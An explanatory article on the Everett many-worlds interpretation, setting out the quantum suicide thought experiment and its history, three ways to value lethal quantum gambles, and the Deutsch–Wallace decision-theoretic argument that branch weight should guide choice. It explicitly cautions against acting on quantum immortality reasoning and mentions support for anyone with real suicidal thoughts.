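# Many-Worlds Reasoning and Quantum Suicide in Existential Gambles

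## Branches, branch weights and three ways to value a lethal gamble

The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, or many-worlds interpretation, is the view that the quantum state of the universe never collapses, so every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. A branch is one of the effectively separate, roughly classical histories into which the quantum state divides. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed the idea in 1957, and people have argued ever since about what someone who believes it should expect and want.

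Part of that argument concerns lethal gambles, such as a bet settled by a quantum event in which the bettor either dies or gets rich. On the ordinary view the bettor risks death, but on Everett's view there are certain to be some branches with a rich bettor and others with a dead one. The best-known version is quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event instantly kills the experimenter in some branches and spares them in others. Later writers replaced the experimenter with a whole civilization. Working out how much such a gamble is worth to an agent who believes in the branches takes some physics and a little decision theory.

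### Superposition and the measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a quantum state, rather than by its position and momentum as classical physics does. We can write this state as a wavefunction, which assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every place where the particle might be found. When several distinct possibilities have nonzero amplitude, the particle is in a superposition of them. Under the Born rule, introduced by the physicist Max Born, the probability of a measurement result is the squared size of its amplitude. If a particle in a box has amplitude α for the left half and β for the right half, a measurement finds it on the left with probability |α|² and on the right with probability |β|², and these probabilities sum to one.

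It is tempting to read a superposition as ordinary ignorance. The particle is really in one half of the box, on this reading, and the state only records our uncertainty about which. The philosopher of physics David Wallace explains why this fails in a non-technical defense of many worlds, *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026). Fire atoms at a barrier with two slits and note where they land on a screen behind it. If each atom simply went through one slit or the other, the probability of its landing at a given spot would be the probability of its getting there through slit 1 plus the probability of its getting there through slit 2. But amplitudes add before anyone squares them:

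|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + a cross term

The cross term can be positive or negative, so atoms land more often than the simple sum gives at some spots and less often at others. This effect, called interference, means that both components of the superposition affect where atoms land on the screen.

An undisturbed quantum state changes smoothly and deterministically, in accordance with the Schrödinger equation. Textbooks add a separate rule for measurement, the collapse postulate, which McKeever and Nazir (2026) set out in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*. Under this rule, immediately after a measurement the system is in the state that corresponds to the result, and the rest of the superposition has gone. But measuring devices are physical systems too, so there is no obvious reason why the particle and the device together should stop obeying the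 Schrödinger equation. If they continue to obey it, the device also enters a superposition, of reading "left" and reading "right". If the device's reading determines whether a cat lives or dies, as in Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, the equation yields a superposition of a living cat and a dead one. The measurement problem is the conflict between this result and the fact that nobody has ever seen such a superposition.

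Everett illustrated this with an observer in a sealed room who measures a particle and writes the result in a notebook. Under the textbook rule, her measurement collapses the state at random. A second observer, outside, applies the Schrödinger equation to the entire room, including her, and calculates that a week later it is still in a superposition of several notebook entries. When he opens the door, he can tell her that his looking has just settled what she wrote a week ago. She can reply that, if so, his own existence may depend on someone else looking. Both have applied the standard theory correctly, yet they contradict each other.

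### What Everett proposed

Princeton accepted Everett's doctoral thesis in March 1957, and a paper with essentially the same content came out that July, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everett's Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*. The much longer manuscript from which he had cut the thesis appeared in 1973 in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, by Everett, Wheeler and colleagues. Everett proposed dropping the collapse postulate, applying the Schrödinger equation to everything, and treating observers as ordinary physical systems.

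To see what follows, take a person who looks at Schrödinger's cat. If the cat is definitely alive, the person ends up in a state of seeing a live cat. If it is definitely dead, the person ends up in a state of seeing a dead one. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that it acts on each term of a superposition separately, so these two facts already fix what happens in the mixed case:

(α alive + β dead) × ignorant → α (alive, sees alive) + β (dead, sees dead)

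Each term on the right-hand side contains an ordinary observer with an ordinary cat and a definite memory, and none contains a person looking at a blurred, half-dead cat. If the observer tells a friend, the friend joins the superposition in the same way, and the rest of the neighborhood soon does too. To each observer, the state seems to have collapsed, though it never did. Everett did not describe his theory in terms of many worlds. The physicist Bryce DeWitt popularized that name in the 1970s.

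Wallace holds that this is what current physics amounts to, since the rival theories that add hidden variables or a real physical collapse reproduce only a fraction of the predictions of quantum mechanics. Most physicists are not persuaded. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open online poll that the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* ran in the summer of 2025. Of the 1,675 people who answered, 11 percent picked many worlds as the interpretation most likely to be correct, and 35.7 percent picked the traditional Copenhagen interpretation.

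### How branches separate, and why nobody can count them

Unlike the two paths of the atom, the live-cat and dead-cat terms don't interfere to any detectable extent, because of a process physicists call decoherence. A cat constantly disturbs the air, light and walls around it, and a live cat disturbs them differently from a dead one, so the surroundings very quickly come to carry a record of which cat is there. Once the records differ enough, the cross terms between the two components almost vanish, and each component develops as if the other did not exist. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, adds that each component also behaves approximately as classical physics would predict, which is why it is called a branch, or a world.

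Branching also happens outside laboratories. Radiation that may or may not mutate a cell causes it, as does any chaotic process that magnifies tiny differences, such as the weather.

Decoherence, however, is a matter of degree. Interference becomes negligible but never reaches exactly zero, and there is no precise moment at which one branch becomes two. So there is no definite number of branches. One description may distinguish 100 branches and a finer one 10,000. Refining the description further eventually produces pieces so small that they interfere again, but there is no sharp line where this starts. Using proportions instead does not solve the problem, because the ratio between two branch counts can change substantially as the description gets finer.

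The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, and the weights of all branches sum to one. Writers also call it measure, intensity or, in the physicist Lev Vaidman's phrase, measure of existence. Total weight stays the same under a finer description. If one branch is divided into a thousand, the thousand weights add up to the original branch's weight. So we can say, to borrow Wallace's example, that tomorrow's sunny branches will have a combined weight of 0.7, although it makes no sense to ask how many of them there will be.

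This rules out counting branches, which many newcomers take to be the obvious way to value a gamble under many worlds. On that approach, a gamble with two possible results leaves two future versions of the gambler, so each result deserves half the concern, whatever the amplitudes. The old branch-counting rule for probability worked the same way, and it contradicts the Born rule whenever the amplitudes differ. It also gives unstable answers, as *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) discusses. Suppose an experimenter measures a particle and, only if the result is "plus", measures again. The second measurement changes the share of "minus" branches from one in two to one in three, though nothing has happened in the "minus" branch. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) proposes a more careful count, which cuts the state into pieces of equal amplitude, and argues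 that the ratios between the numbers of such pieces do not depend on convention. But pieces of equal amplitude have equal weight, so a gambler who counts them is in effect using branch weights.

### What can probability mean if everything happens?

The Born rule gives the probability of each result. If every result occurs, what is it the probability of?

The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) considers an experiment in which standard quantum mechanics predicts result A with probability 1/3 and result B with probability 2/3. After the experiment, the experimenter will have successors, later versions of the same person in different branches, one who sees A and another who sees B. Beforehand, there seems to be nothing to be uncertain about, because someone who knows the quantum state knows that both successors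 will exist. The question "which of them will I be?" presupposes that only one of them continues the experimenter. Even if the experimenter can be uncertain about something, a further argument is needed to show why the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3 rather than, say, one half each.

Everett's long manuscript contains an answer to the question about size. Suppose we want to assign each component of a superposition some positive measure m, which depends only on the size of its amplitude. Suppose also that if we group several components and treat them as one, the measure of the group equals the sum of the measures of its members. By the geometry of quantum states, the squared amplitude of the group is the sum of the squared amplitudes of its members. Now write g(x) for m(√x), so that g takes squared amplitudes as its input. The grouping requirement becomes

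g(x₁ + x₂ + …) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …

and a positive function with this property has to be a constant times x. The measure is therefore the squared amplitude, up to a constant, and setting the total to one fixes the constant. Everett went on to show that in a long series of measurements, the branches whose records depart noticeably from the Born frequencies have a total weight that shrinks toward zero.

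This elegant result shows that there is only one possible additive measure on branches. But people in a branch feel no different because its amplitude is small, and the result doesn't establish that a low-weight branch matters less to them or to the person whose successors they are.

Vaidman tried to find room for real uncertainty with a sleeping pill. The experimenter takes the pill, and while he sleeps somebody moves him to room A or room B according to the result. He wakes with his eyes shut. Each successor can now sensibly ask which room he is in, since there is a fact about it and he does not know it. The numbers, though, do not come out of the story. Vaidman postulates that each successor should set his probability in proportion to the total weight of the branches with that result, and draws from this a rule of conduct that he calls the Behavior Principle: we care about our successors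 in proportion to their weights. (If result B is death, nobody wakes in room B to wonder where he is, so it is far from clear how the story applies to a lethal gamble.)

A more recent defense does not use the pill. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, postulates the Born weights as a law about the records that an observer's successors will hold, and points out that collapse theories also have to assume the Born probabilities. He compares the situation to dealing four aces to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a 1/4 probability of getting it. Baxter acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the card players are different people before the deal, whereas the successors all continue one person. He thinks this makes no difference to the probabilities, but the analogy will not persuade someone who considers that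 difference crucial.

### Expected utility, and three valuations

Decision theorists standardly value ordinary gambles by expected utility. They assign each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent cares about it, then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the products. A rational agent picks the option with the highest total. *Playing games in many worlds* (Freiberger, 2013) uses the example of a bet on an electron's spin that wins £10 if the spin is up and loses £10 if it is down. For someone who hates losing, the win might have utility 5 and the loss −10. If p is the probability of "up" and declining the bet has utility 0, the bet has expected utility 5p − 10(1 − p) and is worth taking when p is above 2/3.

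A believer in many worlds can do the same sum with branch weights in place of probabilities. She could seemingly use other numbers too. Freiberger imagines an agent who feels sorry for the successor on the losing side and counts that branch at 3/4 regardless of the physics. The deaths in a lethal gamble also raise the possibility of leaving some branches out of the sum.

Suppose a gamble leads to branches, each with a weight w and a value v, where v is the utility the agent attaches to how things go in that branch. Three ways of valuing the gamble will matter.

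*Weight-following valuation* adds up the value of every branch, each multiplied by its weight, including the branches in which the agent is dead:

V = sum of w × v over all branches

*Survivors-only valuation* drops the branches without a surviving successor and averages over the rest by their weights:

V = (sum of w × v over surviving branches) ÷ (sum of w over surviving branches)

*Weight-insensitive valuation* looks only at whether a good outcome occurs somewhere, however small the weight of the branch. In its simplest form:

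V = the highest v in any branch with w above zero

Suppose the status quo is worth 100, and a quantum gamble leads to a splendid outcome worth 200 in branches of total weight 0.1 and to destruction, worth 0, in branches of total weight 0.9. Weight-following valuation gives 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20, which is less than 100, so the agent refuses. Survivors-only valuation gives (0.1 × 200) ÷ 0.1 = 200, so the agent accepts. Weight-insensitive valuation also gives 200, because a branch with the splendid outcome exists, so the agent accepts.

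The weight-following agent acts exactly like someone who has never heard of Everett and thinks she faces a 90 percent risk of death, so believing in many worlds doesn't change her choice. The survivors-only agent ignores that risk. If the winning weight fell from 0.1 to one in a million, with destruction in every other branch, the gamble would still be worth 200 to him. His formula also leaves out the value of destruction, so the result doesn't depend on how bad he thinks death is. If destruction counted as −1,000,000 instead of 0, the weight-following total would fall to about −900,000, but the survivors-only figure would stay at 200.

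The two agents who accept the gamble do so for different reasons, and they choose differently in a messier one. Destruction still has weight 0.9, but only weight 0.001 wins the 200, and the remaining 0.099 survives maimed, in a condition worth 1. The survivors-only agent averages over the surviving weight of 0.1, gets (0.001 × 200 + 0.099 × 1) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 3, and refuses. He would accept only if roughly half of the surviving weight won. The weight-insensitive agent still accepts because a branch worth 200 exists.

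| Valuation | Status quo | 0.1 wins, 0.9 destroyed | 0.001 wins, 0.099 maimed, 0.9 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-following | 100 | 20 (refuse) | about 0.3 (refuse) |
| Survivors-only | 100 | 200 (accept) | about 3 (refuse) |
| Weight-insensitive | 100 | 200 (accept) | 200 (accept) |

The example assumes that the status quo has a single outcome, a simplification that favors the weight-insensitive agent. If almost everything physically possible happens in some branch, then staying put also leads to some branch worth 200, and it is hard to see why this agent would prefer any option to any other.

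All three agents have the physics right. They can agree on the quantum state, on every weight in it and on the fact that each outcome occurs, and still respond differently to the gamble. They disagree about how much a branch should matter to the person choosing, and the dispute is over which of these valuations a reasonable agent may have. Physics does constrain the answer, since it rules out counting branches and singles out weight as the only additive measure. David Deutsch and Wallace go further and argue that anyone who accepts the quantum formalism and a few principles of rational choice must value branches by weight. But those principles are claims about rationality, which a survivors-only agent may reject, and the Schrödinger equation alone gives him no obvious reason to accept them.

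## The thought experiment up to 1998: a gun fired by a quantum event

The argument for the survivors-only agent's position is older than the decision theory that Deutsch and Wallace used against it. It starts from Schrödinger's cat and considers what the cat would notice. An outside observer opens the box and finds the animal alive or dead. If a person takes the cat's place, then on Everett's view she will have a living successor in one branch, and nobody will be left to notice anything in the other. From this, one might infer that she can count on finding herself alive. Several people published that inference between 1986 and 1998, apparently independently.

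### Who thought of it

The British physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to publish the thought experiment, in his 1986 book *The Mystery of the Quantum World*. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* retells his argument. Squires imagined a game of quantum "Russian roulette" in which a measurement either kills the player instantly or leaves them unharmed. If there is no life after death, the player can observe only survival, so survival has probability 1 from the player's point of view.

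Histories usually date the roboticist Hans Moravec's version to 1987, although the book that contains it, *Mind Children*, came out in 1988. *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, describes a larger-scale example of his, in which physicists repeatedly try to switch on a particle accelerator and something different goes wrong each time. If a working accelerator would instantly destroy the Earth, the only people left to look at it would be in branches where it had failed, so a long run of failures might be a sign that it is deadly.

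Bruno Marchal, a Brussels researcher who worked on the idea that minds are computations, published the thought experiment in French in 1988 and in English in 1991. He later told a mailing list that as far as he knew he had been the first, and that he had found Moravec's book only afterwards. The philosopher Huw Price described the experiment in *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1997) and credited it to Dieter Zeh, one of the physicists who discovered decoherence. Bruce (2004) reports in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, a popular book on many worlds, that Price welcomed the idea as delightful news about immortality, and that anecdotes suggest many others did too.

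Everett published nothing on the subject. He died of a heart attack in 1982, aged 51 (Scientific American, *The Difficult Birth of the "Many Worlds" Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*), four years before Squires's book appeared. His biographers, the Russian historian Eugene Shikhovtsev and the journalist Peter Byrne, disagree about what he believed in private. Byrne describes their archival research in Scientific American's *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett*. Shikhovtsev, drawing on an acquaintance's memories of 1979 and 1980, writes that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, because at each branching his consciousness had to follow a path that did not lead to death. The claim that an agent should expect always to find itself in a branch where it survives is now called quantum immortality.

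Byrne reports in his 2010 biography that Everett talked privately about quantum suicide, in the form of Russian roulette for high stakes. But Byrne thinks it unlikely that Everett believed in quantum immortality, since it guarantees only that most of your copies die, which is hardly a rational goal. This is a reasonable objection to the view but weaker evidence about Everett, who may have believed something unreasonable. One acquaintance's recollection does not settle the question either.

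### Tegmark's version

Most people now cite the cosmologist Max Tegmark's version. In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Tegmark (1997) looked for an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from the Copenhagen interpretation. (He wrote the paper for a workshop's proceedings, and it appeared in a journal in 1998.) The leading interpretations had made identical predictions for every experiment performed so far, which he thought explained why practical physicists cared so little about choosing between them. He could think of only one experiment for which the predictions would differ.

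The imaginary apparatus is a "quantum gun". Each time somebody pulls the trigger, it measures a particle in an equal superposition of spin up and spin down:

(up + down) ÷ √2

Each result has amplitude 1/√2 and therefore weight 1/2. The gun fires if the result is "down" and only clicks if it is "up". Tegmark stipulates that the gun acts on the result much faster than a person could perceive.

The experimenter first has her assistant pull the trigger ten times with nobody in the way. She hears a random-looking mixture of shots and clicks, as every interpretation predicts. She then stands in front of the gun, and the assistant pulls the trigger ten more times.

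If measurement collapses the quantum state, she is either alive or dead after the first trigger, with a probability of 1/2 each. She should expect to hear a click, or perhaps two, and then nothing. Her chance of hearing ten clicks is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Now suppose that the state never collapses. The first trigger then produces

(1/√2)(up, hears a click) + (1/√2)(down, dead)

Tegmark notes that exactly one observer in this state has perceptions both before and after the trigger, and that she hears a click. He holds that the usual rule for turning amplitudes into probabilities fails here, because probabilities have no meaning for a dead observer, so the experimenter will hear a click "with 100% certainty". The same reasoning applies to every later trigger, and after the tenth she has heard ten clicks. Under collapse theories, the chance of this was only about one in a thousand, so she concludes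 that she has ruled them out with a confidence of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent. She can check that the gun still works by moving out of the way, after which she hears it fire intermittently again.

The assistant has a very different afternoon. He has successors in every branch, and in half of them by weight he sees the experimenter die at the first trigger. He sees her die at the second in a further quarter, and so on. After ten triggers, the branches in which she is dead have a total weight of

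1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024 = 1,023/1,024

which is also about 99.9 percent. The figure that the experimenter takes as her confidence in many worlds is the weight of the branches in which she has been killed.

Even in the one branch where the experimenter survives, the assistant learns little. He has seen an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance on any interpretation, and he can attribute it to luck. Tegmark accepts this, writing that if many worlds is correct, the experimenter can convince herself of it, "but you can never convince anyone else!"

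### The inference to certain survival

Tegmark and Squires both get to their conclusion in a few lines. Spelled out, the inference has five premises:

1. Every possible result of the quantum event occurs, so in some branch the experimenter has a living successor.
2. The dead experience nothing.
3. Death comes before the experimenter can notice the result, so no successor is ever aware of being in a fatal branch.
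4. The living successor continues the experimenter, who can regard that successor's experiences as her own future.
5. What the experimenter should expect depends only on what her successors will experience. Fatal branches get no share of her expectation, and the surviving branches divide all of it among themselves by weight.

From these it follows that the experimenter should expect, with certainty, to survive.

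Premise 1 is Everett's physics. Premise 2 is an assumption about death that most parties to the debate share, and premise 3 stipulates how the apparatus works. Premise 4 is a claim about personal identity, and someone who thinks that branching creates new people could reject it. But the argument depends most on premise 5. After ten triggers, the branches with a survivor have a combined weight of 1/1,024. Under premise 5, the experimenter divides by that figure, which turns a tiny weight into a certainty. This is the same division as in the survivors-only valuation, applied to expectation instead of value.

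The Schrödinger equation does not require this division. The experimenter could instead expect each branch in proportion to its weight, whether or not she is alive to experience it. She would then be almost sure that she would die. Tegmark later changed his mind and concluded that she should expect only the ordinary odds of survival.

Jacques Mallah was already making this objection in November 1998, in an exchange on a mailing list. He argued that the total measure of all your copies falls by a factor exactly equal to your apparent chance of survival. For practical purposes, he wrote, it is as if there were 100 copies of you and somebody killed 50 of them, which makes you 50 percent likely to be killed. Finney (1998), in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality*, disagreed, at least when the 100 copies are identical. They disagreed about whether a lower total measure matters to a person as long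 as some of her copies survive, but neither disputed the physics.

### Three conditions, and why ordinary deaths fail them

After popular magazines wrote about the experiment, Tegmark received many letters about it and posted a cautionary note on his website. The note, which Bruce reproduces, lists three conditions the thought experiment must satisfy.

**The trigger must be quantum.** If the result were fixed by the state of an ordinary deterministic device, it would be the same in every branch, and a fatal result would leave no survivors. Bruce doubts that this condition excludes much. Chaotic processes magnify quantum differences so quickly that a tiny change in the position of an electron on the other side of the world would soon change which balls come out of a lottery machine.

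**Death must come faster than awareness.** Otherwise a successor knows for a second or more that she is about to die, and premise 3 is false. Bruce adds that keeping the player ignorant would not be enough. Suppose a lottery draw settles her fate a few minutes before anything happens, and she avoids hearing the result. She still knows during those minutes that she is almost certainly in a fatal branch, and Bruce says he would be terrified.

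**Death must be virtually certain, with almost no chance of mere injury.** This condition is the biggest obstacle to profiting from the argument, because the survivors-only agent ignores the dead but has to count the injured. Bruce takes a lottery with one chance in 100 million of winning and an imaginary device that fails one time in a hundred, leaving the player injured. The branches with a healthy winner have a weight of about 10⁻⁸ and those with an injured loser about 10⁻², so injured losers outweigh healthy winners by a million to one. For the winners to outweigh the injured by a hundred to one, the device would have to fail less than once in 10¹⁰ operations, and Bruce doubts that any comparable machine has ever been so reliable. So even someone who accepts all five premises and cares about nobody else should refuse the bet.

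Marchal, who did think people can expect to survive from their own point of view, drew a similar conclusion about car crashes. He thought the survivor would probably be in the most normal of the nearby worlds, and so could well be seriously hurt.

Most real deaths fail at least one of these conditions. An illness gives plenty of warning, and a non-fatal accident often leaves someone badly injured. Consciousness also tends to fade gradually. Bruce reports Tegmark's view that he cannot experience a branch from which he is wholly absent, but can enter one in which his thoughts are slowing and his memory is failing, and then one in which they have faded further. The branches in such a decline never divide neatly into those with a fully conscious successor and those with none. The inference needs that division, and without it there is no guarantee that anyone should expect to stay conscious.

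Orzel (2011), a physicist with little patience for the whole idea, sees no reason in *You Will Never Die*, apart from embarrassment, for anyone who accepts many worlds to stop short of believing in immortality. He argues that biological processes are ultimately the accumulated result of many quantum events. In some branch, an improbable run of coincidences therefore keeps Tegmark fully conscious while he watches everyone else decline, and that Tegmark would have no reason to think he was mortal.

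He is probably right that such a branch exists, but premise 5 divides expectation among the surviving branches by weight. As long as a person has some fading successors, they will far outweigh the miraculously alert one, so the person should mainly expect to fade. To expect confidently to be in Orzel's lucky branch just because it exists, one would have to ignore weight.

### A test of physics and a reason to gamble

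Tegmark presented the experiment as a way to answer a question about quantum mechanics, and his experimenter wins no money. Philosophers still disagree about whether ten clicks would be evidence for many worlds, which is a separate question from whether she should have expected to hear them.

In the gambling version, the player ties her survival to winning a lottery, so that every successor who remains is rich. Bruce calls this story a classic and says that people have put it many times, as a challenge, to those who claim to believe in many worlds. It requires a further premise, about value:

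6. In choosing, the player should care only about branches in which she has a living successor.

One can accept the first five premises and reject this one. A player may be sure that she will only ever experience winning and still care that in nearly all branches, by weight, she is dead and her family is grieving. On Everett's view, those branches are as real as the one where she wins the money. They contain people she loves, so anyone who claims she should ignore those branches when deciding whether to play needs to argue for it.

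The physicists and philosophers who write about quantum suicide warn against acting on it. The argument depends on idealized conditions that may be impossible to realize, and on premises that many people who accept the many-worlds interpretation reject. In *Cosmological Koans* (2019), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre allows that we might subjectively survive a death that was instantaneous and all-or-nothing, but he calls it "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to base a life-or-death decision on that possibility. Nobody should treat the argument as a reason to risk their life, and anyone for whom the subject is tied up with real thoughts of suicide should talk to someone they trust or call a crisis line.

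Premise 6 also has no obvious limit. Bruce asks why a player who may discard the branches in which she loses a lottery shouldn't also discard those in which she is sad, and why only one person should do this. He imagines all of humanity connected to a network that painlessly destroys the planet as soon as anybody is unhappy, so that every branch with people left in it is blissful. This removes the most obvious objection to the lottery, because nobody would be left to grieve in the other branches. A survivors-only agent would have to rate this arrangement very highly, even if the planet were destroyed in branches that made up almost all of the total weight.

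## The decision theorem of 1999 to 2012: why branch weight should guide choice

Everett showed that squared amplitude is the only additive measure on branches, but he did not show why anyone should care about it. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch looks for a reason in decision theory. He imagines a player who knows the quantum state and has preferences among guaranteed outcomes, but has no concept of probability. He argues that if she is rational, she will still bet on quantum measurements as if the Born rule gave the odds.

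David Wallace spent more than a decade repairing and strengthening this argument. The mature version is in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), which Bacciagaluppi and Ismael, in *Essay Review*, call a high point of two decades of work on Everett. Philosophers call the result the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. If the theorem holds for lethal gambles, weight-following valuation is the only rational one of the three, and the survivors-only agent is mistaken.

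### The value of an even gamble

Deutsch uses only the principles of decision theory that don't mention probability. Preferences must be transitive, so a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she values two games equally, she can replace one with the other inside a larger game without changing the larger game's value. Payoffs are additive, so getting two separately is as good as getting one equal to their sum. If two players take opposite sides of a bet, so that each gains what the other loses, the values of the two sides add up to zero.

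He measures payoffs in utility, and defines the value of a game as the sure payoff that the player would consider equally good.

Now take a measurement with two possible results, "left" and "right", each with amplitude 1/√2. The game pays 10 on "left" and 30 on "right", and we want to find its value V.

1. Take the other side of the bet. It pays −10 on "left" and −30 on "right", and its value is −V.
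2. Add a guaranteed payment of 40. The game now pays 30 on "left" and 10 on "right", and by additivity its value is 40 − V.
3. This is the original game with the prizes swapped. Since the two amplitudes are equal, Deutsch takes the swap to make no difference, so V = 40 − V, and V is 20.

For payoffs x₁ and x₂, the same steps give (x₁ + x₂)/2. Deutsch calls this the pivotal result of his paper because he finds the value of a gamble starting only from the values of sure things. He describes it as deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'".

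The argument depends mostly on the third step. The first two steps work for any amplitudes, so if swapping the prizes never changed a game's value, every game with two results would be worth the plain average of its payoffs, however unequal the amplitudes. Deutsch needs a reason why the swap leaves the value unchanged only when the amplitudes are equal.

### Swapping the prizes and erasing the record

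The clearest reason comes from Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, who builds on his earlier paper *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*. He considers two bets on a particle whose state has amplitude α for "plus" and β for "minus". Bet A pays a prize on "plus", and bet B pays the same prize on "minus". They lead to these states:

A: α (plus, prize) + β (minus, no prize)

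B: α (plus, no prize) + β (minus, prize)

These are different physical states. After bet A, the laboratory of the successor with the prize contains a record of "plus", and after bet B it contains a record of "minus". But the agent only cares about the prize. Suppose, then, that once the prize has changed hands, each successor erases the record of the result:

A, erased: α (prize) + β (no prize)

B, erased: β (prize) + α (no prize)

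If α equals β, these are the same state, so an agent who preferred one to the other would be preferring that state to itself.

To get from here to the original bets, Wallace reasons backward. The successor who has the prize doesn't care whether anyone erases the record, and neither does the successor without it. If none of her successors will care, the agent has no reason to care now. So she considers bet A as good as A with erasure, which is the same as B with erasure, which is as good as bet B. (Amplitudes are complex numbers, so two amplitudes of equal size can still differ in phase. Erasure can remove that difference too.)

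When α and β differ in size, the two erased states also differ, so the argument fails, which is the asymmetry Deutsch needed.

### Why a branch of weight 2/3 counts double

Suppose the prize goes with a result of weight 2/3:

√(2/3) (plus, prize) + √(1/3) (minus, no prize)

Let the successor who sees "plus" toss a fair quantum coin, with nothing riding on it. The coin divides her branch into two:

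(plus, prize) → √(1/2) (heads, prize) + √(1/2) (tails, prize)

Since √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), the whole state is now

√(1/3) (heads, prize) + √(1/3) (tails, prize) + √(1/3) (minus, no prize)

That successor has her prize either way, so she is indifferent to the toss, and the original agent should be too. There are now three branches with equal amplitudes, and we can swap prizes among them as before.

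We can put a number on this with three tickets, each of which pays the prize in a different one of the three branches. The tickets are equally valuable by the swapping argument, and someone who holds all three is certain to get the prize. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, uses a version of this argument in which the price a player would pay for a ticket doesn't depend on which others she holds. Each ticket is then worth a third of the prize, and the original bet, which amounts to two tickets, is worth two thirds.

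Swapping works only between pieces of equal amplitude, and however finely the agent divides the state into equal pieces, the "plus" side always gets twice as many as the "minus" side. She could instead toss coins in the "minus" branch until it had more pieces, but those pieces would have smaller amplitudes, so she couldn't swap them with pieces in the "plus" branch.

The method extends to any weights that are fractions. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, divide into 51 pieces and 49 pieces of weight 0.01. For an irrational weight, Deutsch compares the game with slightly better and slightly worse games whose weights are fractions, and shrinks the difference between them toward zero.

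### Wallace's ten axioms

Additivity is a very strong assumption. Wallace points out that an agent who accepted it ought to bet her house on a one-in-a-million chance of winning Europe's entire gross national product. Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, and a theory of rational choice ought to allow for that. His 2009 proof therefore replaces additivity with ten weaker axioms. Four, the richness axioms, concern which acts are available to the agent, and the other six concern her preferences.

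An act here is anything she might do, including a measurement followed by payments. A reward is a situation described only by the features she cares about. A macrostate is a somewhat more detailed description that still leaves out microscopic features.

| Axiom | What it requires | Its work in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can give any reward to all her successors | Lets Wallace put any prize in any branch |
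| Branching availability | She can divide a branch into pieces in any proportions | Lets him cut heavy branches into equal parts |
| Erasure | Successors with the same reward can get rid of all other differences between their situations | Brings two bets to the same final state |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts close enough to it | Supplies the small variations that solution continuity needs |
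| Ordering | Her preferences rank all available acts, without cycles | Links a series of indifferences together |
| Diachronic consistency | If some successors will prefer one continuation to another, and none will prefer the reverse, she prefers it now. If all are indifferent, so is she | Carries the successors' attitudes back to the time before branching |
| Microstate indifference | She does not care about microscopic detail within a macrostate | Lets him describe outcomes by their rewards |
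| Branching indifference | She does not care about branching that leaves every successor with the same reward | Makes the coin toss and the erasure harmless |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical states that her acts produce | Makes her indifferent between the two erased bets |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, very small changes to the acts do not reverse this | Excludes infinite and infinitesimal differences in value |

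Wallace derives the theorem from these axioms in stages. He first generalizes the swapping argument to show that if each reward has the same weight under both acts, the agent must be indifferent between them. Next he shows that she can disregard a possible outcome only if its weight is zero. It follows that if two acts have the same two possible rewards, she must prefer the act that gives more weight to the better reward. Wallace calls this the dominance lemma.

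The last stage introduces utilities. Give the best reward utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any reward T in between is the weight u at which the agent is indifferent between getting T for certain and a gamble that yields the best reward with weight u and the worst with the remaining weight. Suppose u is 0.6, and consider an act that yields the best reward with weight 0.5, T with weight 0.3 and the worst with weight 0.2. The successors who get T would not mind exchanging it for the equivalent gamble. After the exchange, the best reward has weight 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 and the worst has weight 0.32. Any act can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst rewards, and the weight on the best reward equals the act's expected utility, with branch weights in place of probabilities. The agent prefers the act that gives the best reward more weight, so she maximizes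 expected utility.

Wallace also describes a simple mathematical model that satisfies all ten axioms, so they don't contradict one another. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) finds some problems in the formal proof and suggests corrections. Most of the philosophical debate, though, has been about whether a rational agent has to accept the axioms.

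### Why accept the axioms?

**Diachronic consistency** rules out conflict between the agent and her successors. Such conflicts happen in ordinary life, and Wallace gives the example of a man who asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. Wallace says we don't usually regard this as a model of rational behavior, and it is possible only because the man's aims are otherwise stable. Deliberate action takes time, so someone whose later selves constantly worked against her plans could not carry any of them out. On Everett's view, a person branches at least trillions of times a second, so a conflict that arose at every branching would be constant.

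The philosopher David Albert devised a joke rule that shows how this axiom works. His agent cares about each branch in proportion to its weight multiplied by her body mass there, because there is more of her in the branches where she is fatter. She is indifferent to dieting itself. Before a bet, though, she wants her successors who win to overeat and those who lose to diet. After the bet, none of them will see any reason to do this, so she would have to hire people to supervise their meals.

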